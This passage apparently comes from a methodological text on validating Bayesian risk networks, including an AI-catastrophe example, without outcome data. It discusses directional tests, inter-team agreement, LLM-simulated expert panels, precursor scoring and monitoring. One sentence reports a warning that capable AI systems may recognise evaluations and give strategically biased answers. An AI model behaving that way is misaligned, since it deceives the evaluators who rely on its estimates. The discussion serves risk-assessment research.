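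In the example network, k can be as high as 10, the value at which a catastrophe always follows an incident with a failed response. Networks with a P(H) anywhere between almost zero and 0.00356 would therefore pass all these tests. If the regulator's limit were 0.0005, P(H) in these networks would range from well below the limit to about seven times the limit, and the regulator could not use directional tests to find out whether its own network met it.

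An extreme-conditions test can detect an error of scale if someone knows a nonzero value or limit for the output in the extreme case. If an airport has one open desk and the officer needs at least a minute for each passenger, no more than 60 passengers can pass in an hour. A network that forecasts 200 must be wrong, even if its output moves in the right direction as the inputs change. There is no comparable limit on the probability that a failed response to an AI incident leads to a catastrophe.

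### A food network in northern Ghana

Passing a behaviour test may show little about whether the size of an output is right. In *Validation approaches of an expert-based Bayesian Belief Network in Northern Ghana*, Kleemann, Celio and Fürst (2017) examined a network that forecasts food supply under different weather and land use. Data were scarce, so experts helped build and validate it. The network passed the extreme-conditions test because its forecast food supply fell under floods, droughts, pressure on land and poverty. But they also found that uncertainty about the network's structure was still high and that the input data were unreliable. They concluded that the network could show general trends but was not reliable for detailed results about single parts of the system.

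Kleemann's dissertation reports that the network put the probability of enough food at 75% for the dry season and 37% for the following rainy season, before the harvest. The network would pass the behaviour test even if the true figures were 55% and 17%, because a drought would still reduce the food supply.

The dissertation also reports that higher incomes might do more for food security than better agricultural programmes. A directional test could confirm that each measure helps, as expected, but it could not compare the sizes of the two effects, which a government with a limited budget would need to do.

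### Eleven directions in a network built with a language model

*Human-AI Construction of Bayesian Networks for Operational Decision Support* (Rahul and Chowdhury, 2026) describes a network that estimates whether people in India intend to consult an Ayurvedic doctor about diabetes. A language model filled in the network's tables instead of human experts. It was run as 100 different respondents and supplied 99 probabilities, at a cost of about six dollars. The researchers then tested 11 directional assumptions from health psychology and reported that seven held, three failed and one was inconclusive. They regarded this result as face validation.

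Seven of the 11 directions held, which is weak evidence for the network. Rahul and Chowdhury argue that random tables could not have produced this pattern, but if each direction were decided by a coin toss, there would be a 27% chance of at least seven holding. They also interpreted the three failures as insights into how customers think, not as possible errors in the network, which means no result could count against it.

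All three assumptions that reportedly failed hold in the published tables. One was that a favourable attitude to Ayurvedic treatment raises the intention to use it. In the tables, a favourable attitude raises the probability of a high intention by between 30 and 72 percentage points, across all 27 combinations of the other three parent variables.

Two of the tests reported as passed show the opposite of the expected effect. People who see greater barriers to Ayurvedic treatment should have a less favourable attitude to it. But for someone in poor health who sees few barriers to conventional medicine, changing the perceived barriers to Ayurvedic treatment from low to high raises the probability of a favourable attitude from 5% to 64%. The probability also rises in the other five combinations. Worse health should make attitudes more favourable, but it makes them less favourable in all nine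 combinations.

Reversed labels for the barriers in the printed table probably do not explain these problems. The tables as printed give an overall probability of high intention of about 0.54, close to the reported 0.534, while reversing the labels would give about 0.59. Checking each table entry against its neighbours would have found the problems. The researchers had reviewed the values manually and judged them plausible.

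The network passes or fails one of the tests depending on how the question is asked. The researchers assumed that people under strong social influence would have a lower intention, and the probability of intention among such people is 0.430, below the average of 0.534. But when the researchers made social influence strong for everyone, the probability rose to 0.609. The results differ because, in this network, people with little confidence in their ability to follow the treatment are the most influenced by others, and it is their low confidence that goes with low intention. Before running a directional test, the modeller therefore has to establish whether the expert is predicting intention among people already under strong influence or the effect of increasing that influence.

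## Does agreement with other models or judgments count as evidence?

The example network would pass directional tests even if its P(H), the probability of a catastrophe, were ten times too low. To check the size of a number without outcome data, a modeller has to compare it with another number, usually from a related model, another team or a panel of experts. Pitchforth and Mengersen's tests of concurrent, convergent and discriminant validity all rely on such comparisons.

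### Choosing the comparison in advance

Suppose an insurer has fitted a small network to incident records for AI systems that have the dangerous capability. Its safeguards node has three states, "full", "partial" and "none", with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The yearly probability of a serious incident is 0.01 with full safeguards, 0.05 with partial safeguards and 0.30 with none. In the example network, safeguards can only hold or fail, so the modeller has to merge "partial" with one of the other states.

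| Probability of an incident, capability present | Example network | Insurer, "partial" counted as holding | Insurer, "partial" counted as failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards hold | 0.02 | 0.023 | 0.010 |
| Safeguards fail | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.11 |

Both figures are within a factor of 1.5 of the example network's if "partial" counts as holding, but are off by a factor of nearly two if it counts as failing. A modeller who has already seen the numbers can easily find a reason for counting it as holding.

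A modeller who tries several comparison models and reports only the best match can make a faulty network look valid. If the network has a 20% chance of matching any one model by luck, trying ten independent models gives an 89% chance of at least one match. The modeller can prevent this by writing down beforehand which model to use, which nodes correspond, how to merge the states and how close the probabilities must be. Someone who has read the other model's definitions but not its probabilities can match the nodes and states.

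The same plan should name a model that ought to differ from the network, and specify where. For the example network, this could be a model of ordinary service outages at the same AI companies. The same staff respond to both, so the success rates for R might well be similar, but outages should be much more common than serious incidents. If the experts had given nearly the same probability for both, the modeller would suspect that they were remembering outages when they answered the question about incidents. A bad network could fail this test, unlike a comparison with a model of students moving through school.

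### Seven teams and one ammonia store

The best evidence on how far separate teams agree comes from industrial safety. As noted in the first section, Rae and colleagues found that different teams' assessments of the same plant commonly differed by a factor of more than a thousand, and at the extreme by a factor of a million. The organisers' reports explain how the teams worked and why they disagreed.

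The first of two European exercises ran from 1988 to 1990 with 11 teams. Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou (2000), in *ASSURANCE*, recall that its results differed very widely and that the organisers could not trace the causes in enough detail. They therefore set up a second exercise, also called ASSURANCE, to find those causes. The paper came out before the organisers had compared the new teams' frequencies, so although Rae and colleagues cite it, the figures for the spread must come from their other sources.

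*Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports the results of seven teams' analyses of a plant that stored ammonia in one refrigerated 15,000-tonne tank and ten pressurised 100-tonne tanks. The teams received the same documents, visited the site together, shared the answers to their questions and adopted common assumptions. Their estimates of both the frequency and the consequences of accidents still differed greatly.

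Some of the spread came from gaps in scientific knowledge. Lauridsen and colleagues also describe "operational" causes, which are analysts' choices about which failure database to use, how to divide the system into parts, which physical model to apply and where to stop the analysis. National regulations and the analysts' backgrounds influence these choices. Even analysts running the same computer code can get significantly different results.

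The organisers looked for causes by breaking the calculations into small elements and giving the teams specific cases to work through. Two teams with Bayesian networks could do the same, and should even when their final answers agree. Suppose the probability of an incident in a second network is 0.1876, ten times the example network's figure, and the probability that an incident becomes a catastrophe is 0.0019, a tenth of the example network's figure. Both networks give a P(H) of 0.000356, even though they differ on both of the probabilities that produce it.

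A team's own error range is a poor substitute for comparing its estimates with other teams' estimates. Lauridsen and colleagues cite an early exercise on the reliability of engineered systems in which the teams' own error ranges were significantly narrower than the spread of estimates between teams.

### Why disagreement is the stronger evidence

When two estimates of the same quantity differ, simple arithmetic gives a minimum for the error. If the higher estimate is F times the lower, then wherever the truth lies,

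(higher ÷ truth) × (truth ÷ lower) = F

so at least one of the two estimates is wrong by a factor of √F or more. For a thousandfold difference this is about 32, and for a millionfold difference it is 1,000. If one team forecasts a catastrophe every 2,800 system-years and another every 2.8 million, the best case for the worse of the two teams is a true figure of one in about 89,000, with both teams wrong by a factor of 32. The calculation doesn't show which team is further from the truth.

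Agreement gives no such guarantee. Each team's estimate can be written as

estimate = truth × shared error × own error

When a modeller divides one team's estimate by another's, the true value and the shared error cancel, leaving only the teams' individual errors. If every team's estimate is ten times too low for the same reason, the estimates can still match exactly. Averaging over more teams reduces the individual errors but not the shared one.

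Agreement is still some evidence when the teams had little in common, because independent errors would rarely coincide. So the modeller needs to know what the teams shared as well as how close their answers were.

### Matching a tumour board

In medicine, researchers often compare a network with the decisions of a tumour board. Hikal and colleagues' larynx network matched 419 of 460 decisions, or 91%, and they publish a breakdown of these matches by treatment. The last column gives the matches for a rule that recommends surgery alone for every patient.

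| Treatment | Patients who received it | Network's matches out of 92 | Matches for "surgery for everybody" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 80 | 84 | 80 |
| Radiation with chemotherapy | 9 | 86 | 83 |
| Radiation alone | 3 | 90 | 89 |
| Chemotherapy | 0 | 67 | 92 |
| Immunotherapy | 0 | 92 | 92 |
| Total | | 419 | 436 |

The network did slightly better than the crude rule on the three treatments that patients received. It lost that advantage on chemotherapy, which it favoured for 25 patients who did not get it. The perfect score for immunotherapy means little because nobody in the sample had it, as Hikal and colleagues acknowledge.

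*A Treatment Decision Model for Cutaneous Squamous Cell Carcinoma* tests a network that chooses between surgery and the immunotherapy drug cemiplimab for skin cancer. The network matched the treatment given in 63 of 66 cases (95.5%), while always choosing surgery would have matched 55. It identified nine of the 11 patients who received the drug. The tumour board considered only some of the 66 cases, but its members had helped to refine the network's probabilities, so the agreement partly reflects experts agreeing with their own judgments.

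The three mismatches are more informative than the matches. In two, the network favoured surgery for patients who could not have it, one because the tumour was in the corner of the eye and the other because of severe illness. It had no node for either problem. In the third, it favoured the drug, but the doctors operated. The cancer came back about three months later, and the patient then received the drug. The study counts this case as an error by the network, though the drug may have been the better first choice. One relapse can't settle that, since the patient might also have relapsed if given the drug first.

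Hikal and colleagues took their network's probabilities from published guidelines that clinicians also follow. Even perfect agreement between the network and the doctors might therefore show only that both used the same guidelines, and it would not test the network against patients' outcomes.

A match is also weak evidence that the probabilities are the right size. The skin cancer network recommends whichever treatment has the higher probability. In the relapse case, these were 80% for the drug and 70% for surgery, but 8% and 7% would have led to the same recommendation.

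### Several models and one ranking

If no single model is very trustworthy, a modeller can build several. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report an emerging consensus for this approach at a workshop of 22 experts on AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. They argue that confidence should increase when models built on different assumptions give similar estimates. When the estimates differ, the difference shows which assumptions matter most. Rae and colleagues make the related point that several assessments of an industrial plant might each reveal something useful about its safety, even if their totals differ wildly.

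Jackson and colleagues suggest combining models by Bayesian model averaging, which weights each model by its probability of predicting well. This works in weather forecasting, where new outcomes keep correcting the weights, but the weights hardly change when the event is rare. If the example network and a rival with ten times its risk start with equal weights, the average P(H) is 0.0020. After 100 system-years without a catastrophe, the example network has 58% of the weight and the rival 42%, and the average is still 0.0017. The result depends mostly on which models the team included and the starting weights it chose.

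Jackson and colleagues also argue that agreement on decisions may matter more than absolute accuracy. Two models could give very different figures for yearly damage and still rank two interventions in the same order. The five versions of the example network from the section on structure can be used to test this idea. The table gives catastrophes per million system-years, first with no intervention and then after each of three measures.

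| Structure | No intervention | Capability removed | Safeguards always hold | Response always succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 360 | 53 | 130 | 190 |
| Dangerous systems better guarded | 210 | 64 | 130 | 110 |
| Dangerous systems harder to guard | 650 | 31 | 130 | 340 |
| Dangerous incidents harder to contain | 640 | 32 | 230 | 190 |
| Dangerous systems harder both to guard and to contain | 1,200 | 19 | 230 | 340 |

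Removing the capability ranks first in all five networks, even though their risk estimates span an almost sixfold range. If all three measures were equally expensive and a government could afford only one, it would not need to know which network was right. Better safeguards rank second in three networks and a better response ranks second in the other two, so a government choosing between those two measures would need to find out how well developers guard their dangerous systems and how hard the resulting incidents are to contain.

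A ranking is also not enough when some measures require larger sacrifices than others. Removing the capability prevents about 150 catastrophes per million system-years in the second network and about 1,200 in the last. If removing it also meant giving up a valuable product, it might be worthwhile in the last network but not in the second.

There is some evidence that analysts can agree on rankings even when they disagree widely on numbers. In the ammonia exercise, the teams that used probabilities put the accident scenarios in broadly the same order despite large differences in their frequencies. This may be because some errors, such as choosing a database with pessimistic failure rates, shift all of a team's frequencies in the same direction. But Lauridsen and colleagues also report that deterministic methods, which judge an accident by its possible consequences and ignore its frequency,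 could lead to a completely different ranking, so the agreement was limited to teams that took frequency into account.

### Errors that the models share

The five networks above all have the same nodes and the same table for H. None of them can represent many systems failing at once, so their agreement on the best measure is no evidence about a catastrophe that begins that way. Teams that work separately can also build networks that share a limitation like this if they make the same simplifying assumption.

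Independence between the steps of an attack is one such assumption. Jackson and colleagues write that most current AI risk models assume their parameters are independent, which is rarely justified, because an AI system that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at the others. Suppose an attack has five steps, and AI systems succeed at each step half the time on average. If the steps are independent, the whole attack succeeds with probability 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Now suppose half the systems succeed at each step 90% of the time, and the other half succeed 10% of the time. The average for each step is still 50%, but the whole attack succeeds about 30% of the time. Ten teams that all assumed independence could agree on 3%, and all would be too low by a factor of more than nine.

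The ten teams might even have excellent data, since the success rate for each step is correct. Only a team whose model had a different structure, or an experiment that ran whole attacks, would reveal the mistake. A model that uses an unusual method, even a cruder one, is therefore more useful for comparison than another model of the familiar kind.

Before counting agreement between models as evidence, a team could list the experts, data, literature and main assumptions behind each model and mark those the models share. If two models share everything except the people who entered the numbers, comparing them checks for errors in entering the numbers, which is closer to verification than to validation. If they share only their definitions, a close match is hard to explain unless both are near the truth or they agree by chance. Most comparisons fall between these cases, and nobody has a reliable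 way to calculate from such a list how much the agreement should count.

### Language models as simulated experts

A large risk model may need thousands of judgments, and few people know both AI and the field it might affect. Some teams therefore ask language models to act as experts. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) created panels of five personas, such as a malware analyst and a security compliance officer, all run on the same language model. The personas follow the Delphi method. They give estimates and reasons in rounds, and another instance of the model summarises their answers between rounds.

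Lorenz and Fritz first tested the panels on questions with known answers. They hid one AI agent's success rate on a cybersecurity benchmark, showed the panel the other agents' results, and asked it to estimate the missing figure. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on three benchmarks. When the researchers removed the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlation between the estimates and the true results fell from above 0.9 to below zero on two of the benchmarks. This discriminant check shows that the panels were using what they knew about the agents and not just finding a pattern in the numbers. The panellists' uncertainty ranges were less realistic, containing the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

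They then compared the simulated panels with two panels of human experts who had estimated how likely attackers were to develop malware successfully with help from AI systems of different abilities. The two human panels differed from each other by an average of 16.6 percentage points. GPT-5.1 came within 5.0 points of one, so it must have been at least 11.6 points from the other. Whether the simulated panel agreed with human experts therefore depends on which human panel the researchers had in mind, and they would have had to choose it before seeing the results. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, similarly report that their simulated experts aligned closely with one of two human groups.

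*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) compares simulated experts with nine human specialists on a model of ransomware attacks. The simulated probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Simulated estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were often lower than the human ones, by up to 70%. These differences compound because the model multiplies its factors. If the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per attack were each half of the human figure, the estimated risk would be one eighth as large. The study concludes that its simulated experts may systematically underestimate the total risk, although this assumes that the human figures are closer to the truth.

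The gap between simulated and human experts also tends to widen as questions move further from existing data. Lorenz and Fritz used two language models to repeat a well-known study in which specialists estimated how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea level. For 2050 under high warming, both models gave a median of about 65 mm, while the specialists' median was 120 mm. For 2300, the two models differed by a factor of 2.6. Questions about unprecedented catastrophes are even further from existing data.

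### How independent are the simulated experts?

Five personas run on one language model do not give five independent opinions, because they share the same training data and tendencies. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ransomware study, different personas on the same model initially differed by 2.4 percentage points, and by only 0.5 after reading the summary of each other's answers. The same persona on different models differed by 4.8 points at first and 4.4 afterwards. A panel that combines several companies' models is therefore better than a panel of many personas on one model. Close agreement within a single-model panel is a poor measure of its uncertainty, and Lorenz and Fritz recommend looking at the first-round spread and the differences between models instead.

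Models from different companies can make the same mistake. One question in the ransomware study was about the size of the ransom payment when a victim pays. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay, and that those who do pay an average of $550,000. Four of the five personas on GPT-5.1 and four of the five on Claude Opus 4.1 started by multiplying the two numbers, which gives $165,000 per successful attack. The question's wording was ambiguous, but the human experts had mostly read it as intended.

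If the researchers had compared only the two AI panels, they would have seen agreement. They found the problem because both panels disagreed with the humans, and they then read the personas' reasoning to find out why. After they clarified the question, GPT-5.1's estimates stayed within 6% of the human median at every level of AI capability. This is a good argument for using simulated experts alongside human ones, because the written reasons made the cause easy to find and the exercise was easy to repeat.

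Checking one language model against itself provides weaker evidence. Murray and colleagues gave their simulated experts results from two cybersecurity benchmarks that measure similar abilities, and the estimates differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points. They concluded that the method was internally consistent, which is reasonable as a claim about reliability. But any error in the language model's assumptions about attackers would affect both estimates equally, so the comparison wouldn't reveal it.

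Using AI systems to estimate AI risk also introduces circularity. Jackson and colleagues point out that the systems giving the estimates have the same kind of architecture as the systems being assessed. If developers and researchers have overlooked something such systems can do, it will also be missing from their training text, and probably from their estimates. Jackson and colleagues also warn that more capable systems may recognise when they are part of an evaluation and give strategically biased answers. Tests on questions with known answers offer limited protection against this, because a system could be accurate on every question people can check and biased only on the rest.

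Because human experts are scarce and have biases of their own, Jackson and colleagues call for methods that combine them with simulated experts rather than rejecting the simulated ones. One option is to have language models estimate all the parameters, then ask human specialists who have not seen those estimates to answer a random sample of the same questions. If the simulated estimates differed greatly from human judgment on a tenth of the questions, a sample of 30 would include at least one of those questions about 96% of the time. The prompts given to the language models should not reveal which questions are in the sample, and the team should decide beforehand how large a difference would make it distrust the remaining estimates. The sample would not reveal mistakes that the specialists also make.

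## How can predictions be tested when the target event is rare?

Pitchforth and Mengersen allow modellers to test predictive validity without observations of the real system, by comparing the network with a hypothesised model of how the system behaves. However, agreement among models and experts can hide a mistake they all share, which observations might reveal.

Their reason is that a lack of outcome data should not rule out testing the network's behaviour. A hypothesised model gives the modeller something definite to compare with the network's output, and the network can fail that comparison. They cite a study of construction delays that used case studies to form alternative networks for this purpose.

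One objection to testing a network against a hypothesised model is that this compares beliefs with beliefs. Case studies bring in some real events, but somebody has to choose and interpret them. Rae and colleagues cite the risk researchers Aven and Heide, who distinguish two ways a risk assessment can be valid: its numbers can be close to the true risk, or its probabilities can adequately describe the assessor's uncertainty. A match with a hypothesised model can support a claim of the second kind of validity but is little evidence of the first. It would be clearer to call this comparison a consistency test and keep "predictive" for tests that use observations, even if they cover only part of the network.

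### Scoring the nodes that people can observe

A network usually has some nodes whose states people observe regularly, and a modeller can score the forecasts for those. A scoring rule gives each forecast a penalty once the outcome is known. The Brier score, which is common in weather forecasting, is

B = ½ Σ (eᵢ − pᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the forecast probability of state i, and eᵢ is 1 for the state that occurred and 0 for the others. The score is 0 for a forecast that was certain and right, and 1 for one that was certain and wrong. The rule is "proper", meaning that forecasters minimise their expected penalty by stating what they really believe. Adding up the absolute errors instead would not be proper, because someone who thought rain had a 60% chance would do best to announce 100%.

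Spiegelhalter, Franklin and Bull applied the Brier score to an expert-built network in *Assessment, criticism and improvement of imprecise subjective probabilities* (2013, the online reissue of a study from about 1990). Three children's heart specialists had estimated 999 probabilities for how 27 heart conditions appear in newborn babies. The researchers compared these estimates with the records of 200 babies, all collected later. For babies with a narrowed aortic valve, the specialists' figures gave a probability of 0.954 that the main problem would be heart failure and 0.046 that it would be a murmur without symptoms. One such baby had only the murmur, so the score was ½ × (0.954² + 0.954²) = 0.91. The average score over 3,944 questions was 0.12.

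A poor score can mean that a condition varies a lot from baby to baby, even if the specialists know exactly how much it varies, so the researchers also compared the stated probabilities with the observed frequencies. Of 297 events given a probability between 41% and 50%, 131 occurred, or 44%. The specialists were less reliable when they ruled something out. They gave 3,210 events a probability of zero, and 74 of those were reported to have happened, although some of the telephone reports may have been inaccurate. The logarithmic score is −ln p, where p is the probability given to the outcome that occurred, so a single such event makes the penalty infinite.

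The example network also assigns zero probability to a catastrophe when there is no serious incident. Changing that zero to one in 10,000 would raise P(H), the probability of a catastrophe, by 28%.

### Precursors in the example network

A precursor is a more frequent event on the path to the target event. In the example network, serious incidents (I) are precursors of catastrophe. Over 100 independent system-years, the network predicts about 1.9 incidents, and the probability of having none is (1 − 0.01876)^100 = 0.15. Under a rival with ten times the incident rate, that probability is about one in a billion. Sixteen system-years without an incident would favour the network over this rival by 20 to 1, compared with the 930 system-years needed using catastrophes alone.

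If two incidents occur in 100 system-years, the logarithmic scores add up to 9.8 for the example network and 23.7 for the rival. The difference of 13.9 is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so the ratio is about a million to one in favour of the example network.

Networks with predicted incident rates closer to the example network's are harder to rule out. A record with no incidents favours the example network over one that predicts twice its incident rate by only 7 to 1. The same record favours a network that predicts a tenth of the example network's rate over the example network by 5.5 to 1.

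But P(H) also depends on the probability that an incident becomes a catastrophe, which is 0.019 in the example network. Counting incidents does not test that probability.

| Network | Probability of an incident | Probability that an incident becomes a catastrophe | P(H) | Probability of no incidents in 100 system-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example network | 0.01876 | 0.019 | 0.000356 | 0.15 |
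| Incidents ten times as common | 0.1876 | 0.019 | 0.00356 | about one in a billion |
| Incidents ten times as dangerous | 0.01876 | 0.19 | 0.00356 | 0.15 |

The first and third networks make identical forecasts about incidents, so the modeller has to compare them on how incidents end. Each incident that ends without a catastrophe is 0.981 ÷ 0.81 = 1.21 times as probable under the first network as under the third. It would take 16 such incidents, or about 850 system-years, to favour the first network by 20 to 1. The modeller can therefore use precursors to test the first part of the path quickly, but the last part is almost as hard to test as it is without them.

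### The nuclear precursor record

Nuclear regulators have used this method the longest. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) describes a programme that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up in 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island. Analysts screen plants' reports of failures and unusual events. For each serious event, they estimate the conditional probability that it would have led to core damage (severe damage to the reactor's fuel). Adding these probabilities and dividing by the number of reactor-years gives an estimate of how often core damage occurs.

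The same calculation works on the example network. Suppose 100 system-years contain two incidents, and the response succeeds in one and fails in the other. The network's probabilities of catastrophe are 0.01 and 0.10 respectively, so the estimate is 0.11 ÷ 100 = 0.0011 per system-year, about three times P(H). However, the 0.01 and 0.10 come from the network's own table. The nuclear programme has the same limitation. *An interpretation of accident precursor data* explains that analysts assign probabilities to the further events that would have completed the accident.

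The table compares estimates of core damage. The figures for 1969 to 1981 are from Sattison. *Status Report on Accident Sequence Precursor Program and Related Initiatives* (Travers, 1998) gives the later precursor figure and the results of risk models that plant operators had built for their own plants. The last row is from *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018).

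| Basis of the estimate | Core damage accidents per million reactor-years |
|---|---|
| US precursors, 1969–1979 | 2,300 |
| US precursors, 1980–1981 | 160 |
| US precursors, 1992–1997 | 13 |
| US plant risk models | 62 on average, ranging from 1.2 to 370 |
| Actual core damage accidents worldwide | 330, with a 95% range of 100 to 1,000 |

The plant models' average was almost five times the precursor estimate for 1992 to 1997. Travers considered the two consistent to within an order of magnitude and saw no sign that the plant models were too optimistic. But he wrote that the precursor results were not enough to verify the models, because the precursor method leaves out some accident paths and can count others twice. Sattison warns that the programme's methods changed too much over the years to compare its results, so the first three rows do not show a simple trend.

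A few precursors can also account for most of the total risk. Hunter (2025), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, counts 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, two of which account for about 65% of that total. Statisticians have proposed other ways to estimate a frequency from precursors, but they cannot check which is most accurate because nobody knows the true frequency. *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data* therefore compared four methods only with one another.

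Actual accidents provide a rough check. Wheatley and colleagues count five damaged cores in about 15,000 reactor-years: three at Fukushima and one each at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. If the true rate were 10 per million reactor-years, the expected number would be 0.15. Even with Fukushima counted as a single accident, the probability of three or more would be about one in 2,000. At 100 per million, the usual limit for older plants, that probability would be 19%. The record is therefore good evidence that the historical worldwide average was higher than 10 per million, but it does not refute a low figure for a modern plant.

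Precursors can also miss the kind of event that matters most. For Japan, South Korea and India together, Wheatley and colleagues estimate about 1,350 core damage accidents per million reactor-years. Without the events connected with the 2011 earthquake and tsunami, the estimate would be 140, so an analyst using only the ordinary precursors would have arrived at about a tenth of the full estimate. Both numbers rest on crude severity scores. Ayoub and Sornette (2022), in *Comprehensive empirical assessment of nuclear power risks*, likewise find that the severities of most precursors follow one statistical pattern and those of the largest events follow another. The example network's 0.019 could similarly be right for ordinary incidents and much too low for a rare kind.

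The programme has been more successful at finding gaps in the models. Travers reports that about 15% of the precursors from 1994 to 1996 involved causes or conditions that the plant models did not specifically include. In one 1997 precursor, two pumps were damaged because the water level in a tank was too low, which the models had not explicitly considered. According to Wheatley and colleagues, the NRC's own models failed to capture 30% of the precursors from 2000 to 2010. Comparing models with precursors is a stronger test of content validity than asking experts what is missing, because the events have already happened and either fit the model or don't.

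### Testing one link by experiment

Researchers can test some links without waiting for a real incident. Suppose they run incident drills for response teams and decide at random whether each drill involves a system with the dangerous capability (C). The original network has no arrow from C to R, so it forecasts a 90% success rate in both groups. The rival network, which has that arrow, forecasts 70% with the capability and 98.6% without it. If teams succeeded in 28 of 40 drills with the capability and 39 of 40 without it, the result would count against the original network, because a gap this large in that direction would arise less than once in 1,000 such experiments if the capability made no difference.

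Random assignment matters because other differences between real incidents could hide the effect. For example, the developers of the most capable systems may also have the best response teams, so their incidents could look as easy to contain as anyone else's. In the experiment, both kinds of drill go to similar teams.

Jackson and colleagues call such a check partial model validation. Their example is trials that measure how much an AI model helps novice hackers. They suggest comparing a trial's results with the risk model's estimate before adding those results to the model. If the modeller first changes 0.9 to match the drills, the network will match them automatically and the comparison will not test it. Rae and colleagues make a similar point about the NRC's reliability studies, which feed observed failures into larger risk calculations and so do not provide independent evidence that those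 calculations are accurate.

A trial tests a link only under the trial's conditions. Staff may respond faster when they expect a drill, and a simulated attacker may adapt less than a real one. The researchers could make some drills unannounced and vary their difficulty to see whether the success rate changes. But they cannot stage a catastrophe to test the last table entry, the 0.10 probability that a failed response leads to catastrophe.

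### Forecasting past periods

In a back-test, the modeller chooses a past date, builds the network using only information available by then, and forecasts the period that followed. The modeller then scores the forecast, moves the date forward, and repeats the process. This can produce several years of results without waiting.

The main danger in testing a network on past years is hindsight. Experts who remember a year with many incidents cannot easily give the probabilities they would have given beforehand. They may also include a node because they know it later mattered. Restricting them to old documents does not remove what they remember, and a language model trained on later text has the same problem. The best protection is a dated copy of a network built at the time. Without one, the team can also ask the same experts to forecast the coming year. If their forecasts are much less accurate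 for that year than for the past ones, hindsight probably helped them.

The nuclear programme's analysts skipped the events of 1982 and 1983 to save time, and returned to them only between 1994 and 1997. Their results are useful for judging how dangerous those events were but, because they came after the events, they do not show what an analyst in 1981 would have predicted.

The past outcomes may also be uncertain. Participants in the workshop described by Jackson and colleagues noted that reports of past incidents can vary widely between sources, especially in estimates of damage. Modellers should choose a source before seeing the forecasts, because otherwise they could pick the one that makes the network look most accurate.

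### Monitoring a network in use

Once a network is in use, the modeller can check each new observation against it. Leonelli, Ramanathan and Wilkerson (2021), in *Sensitivity and robustness analysis in Bayesian networks with the bnmonitor R package*, describe software that does this. Its node monitors measure how surprising a series of observations is:

Z = Σ(Sₖ − Eₖ) ÷ √(ΣVₖ)

Here Sₖ is the logarithmic score for observation k, and Eₖ and Vₖ are the mean and variance of that score if the network is correct. With many observations, a correct network should give a Z between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time.

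For a two-state node with a fixed probability below one half, Z is the number of events minus the expected number, divided by the standard deviation. Five incidents in 100 system-years would give (5 − 1.876) ÷ 1.357 = 2.3, which is above the warning level. The exact probability of five or more incidents by chance is 4%, but the normal curve implies about 1% for a Z this high, so the usual interpretation exaggerates the evidence when events are rare. A record with no incidents would not trigger a warning until about 200 system-years had passed.

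A parent-child monitor makes the same calculation for one combination of parent states, so it can show which table entry is wrong. Suppose four of the five incidents occurred in the 24 system-years when the capability was present and the safeguards held. With a table entry of 0.02, the expected number of incidents in those years was 0.48, so Z is 5.1 and the modeller should question the entry. Leonelli and colleagues tried these monitors on a network learned from the records of 392 women. The monitors showed that the network forecast diabetes poorly for women with low blood glucose and a high body mass index, but well for the other combinations of the two.

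Conflict measures work on a single case. They compare the probability of observing several things together with what it would be if they were independent:

conflict = ln[P(a) × P(b) ÷ P(a and b)]

A positive value means that the observations fit together badly. The value is ln(0.7 × 0.01876 ÷ 0.00196) = 1.9 for an incident involving a system without the dangerous capability, and −1.1 for one involving a system with it. A single positive value may mean only that something unusual happened, or that an auditor overlooked the capability. Under the network, about one incident in ten involves a system without the capability, and the probability that five of the first ten do is about one in 500. That result would give the modeller good reason to suspect the table or the audits.

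New observations can also correct the network. Spiegelhalter and colleagues treated each range that the three specialists had agreed on as an imaginary sample of patients. The specialists expected 30% to 40% of babies with an underdeveloped left heart to make a grunting sound, so the researchers treated this range as 32 grunting babies out of 91. After 7 of 19 real babies grunted, the new estimate was 39 ÷ 110 = 0.355. A wider initial range would count as fewer imaginary patients, so real patients would change the estimate faster. The modeller should score the network's prediction against each observation before using that observation to update the network.

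### Missing reports and changing systems

All these tests depend on people reporting what happens. US law requires nuclear plants to report safety failures, and Sattison considers compliance almost complete because every plant has permanent inspectors and the penalties are severe. Even so, in *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database*, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues had to compile their own list of about 900 events because no comprehensive public one existed. Jackson and colleagues expect worse problems with AI, where near misses are poorly documented and developers may publicise successes more readily than failures.

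Missing reports can greatly weaken a precursor test. If every incident is reported, 100 system-years without an incident favour the example network over the rival with ten times its incident rate by about 160 million to one. If only one incident in ten becomes public, 100 system-years without a public report have a probability of 0.83 under the example network and 0.15 under the rival, which favours the example network by only 5.5 to 1.

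A modeller can estimate how many incidents are missing by comparing two independent lists. If a public database contains 10 incidents, inspectors have found 8, and 4 appear on both lists, the database contains half of the inspectors' incidents, so its 10 incidents are probably about half of a total of 20. This estimate will usually be too low, because the most visible incidents tend to appear on both lists and the least visible on neither.

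The system may also change before enough data accumulate. Distinguishing the example network from a rival with twice its incident rate, at odds of 20 to 1, would typically take about 500 system-years. That is ten years with 50 independent systems, and developers will have replaced the systems and their safeguards several times by then. Jackson and colleagues note that most current AI risk models describe a single moment, although attackers and defenders keep adapting.

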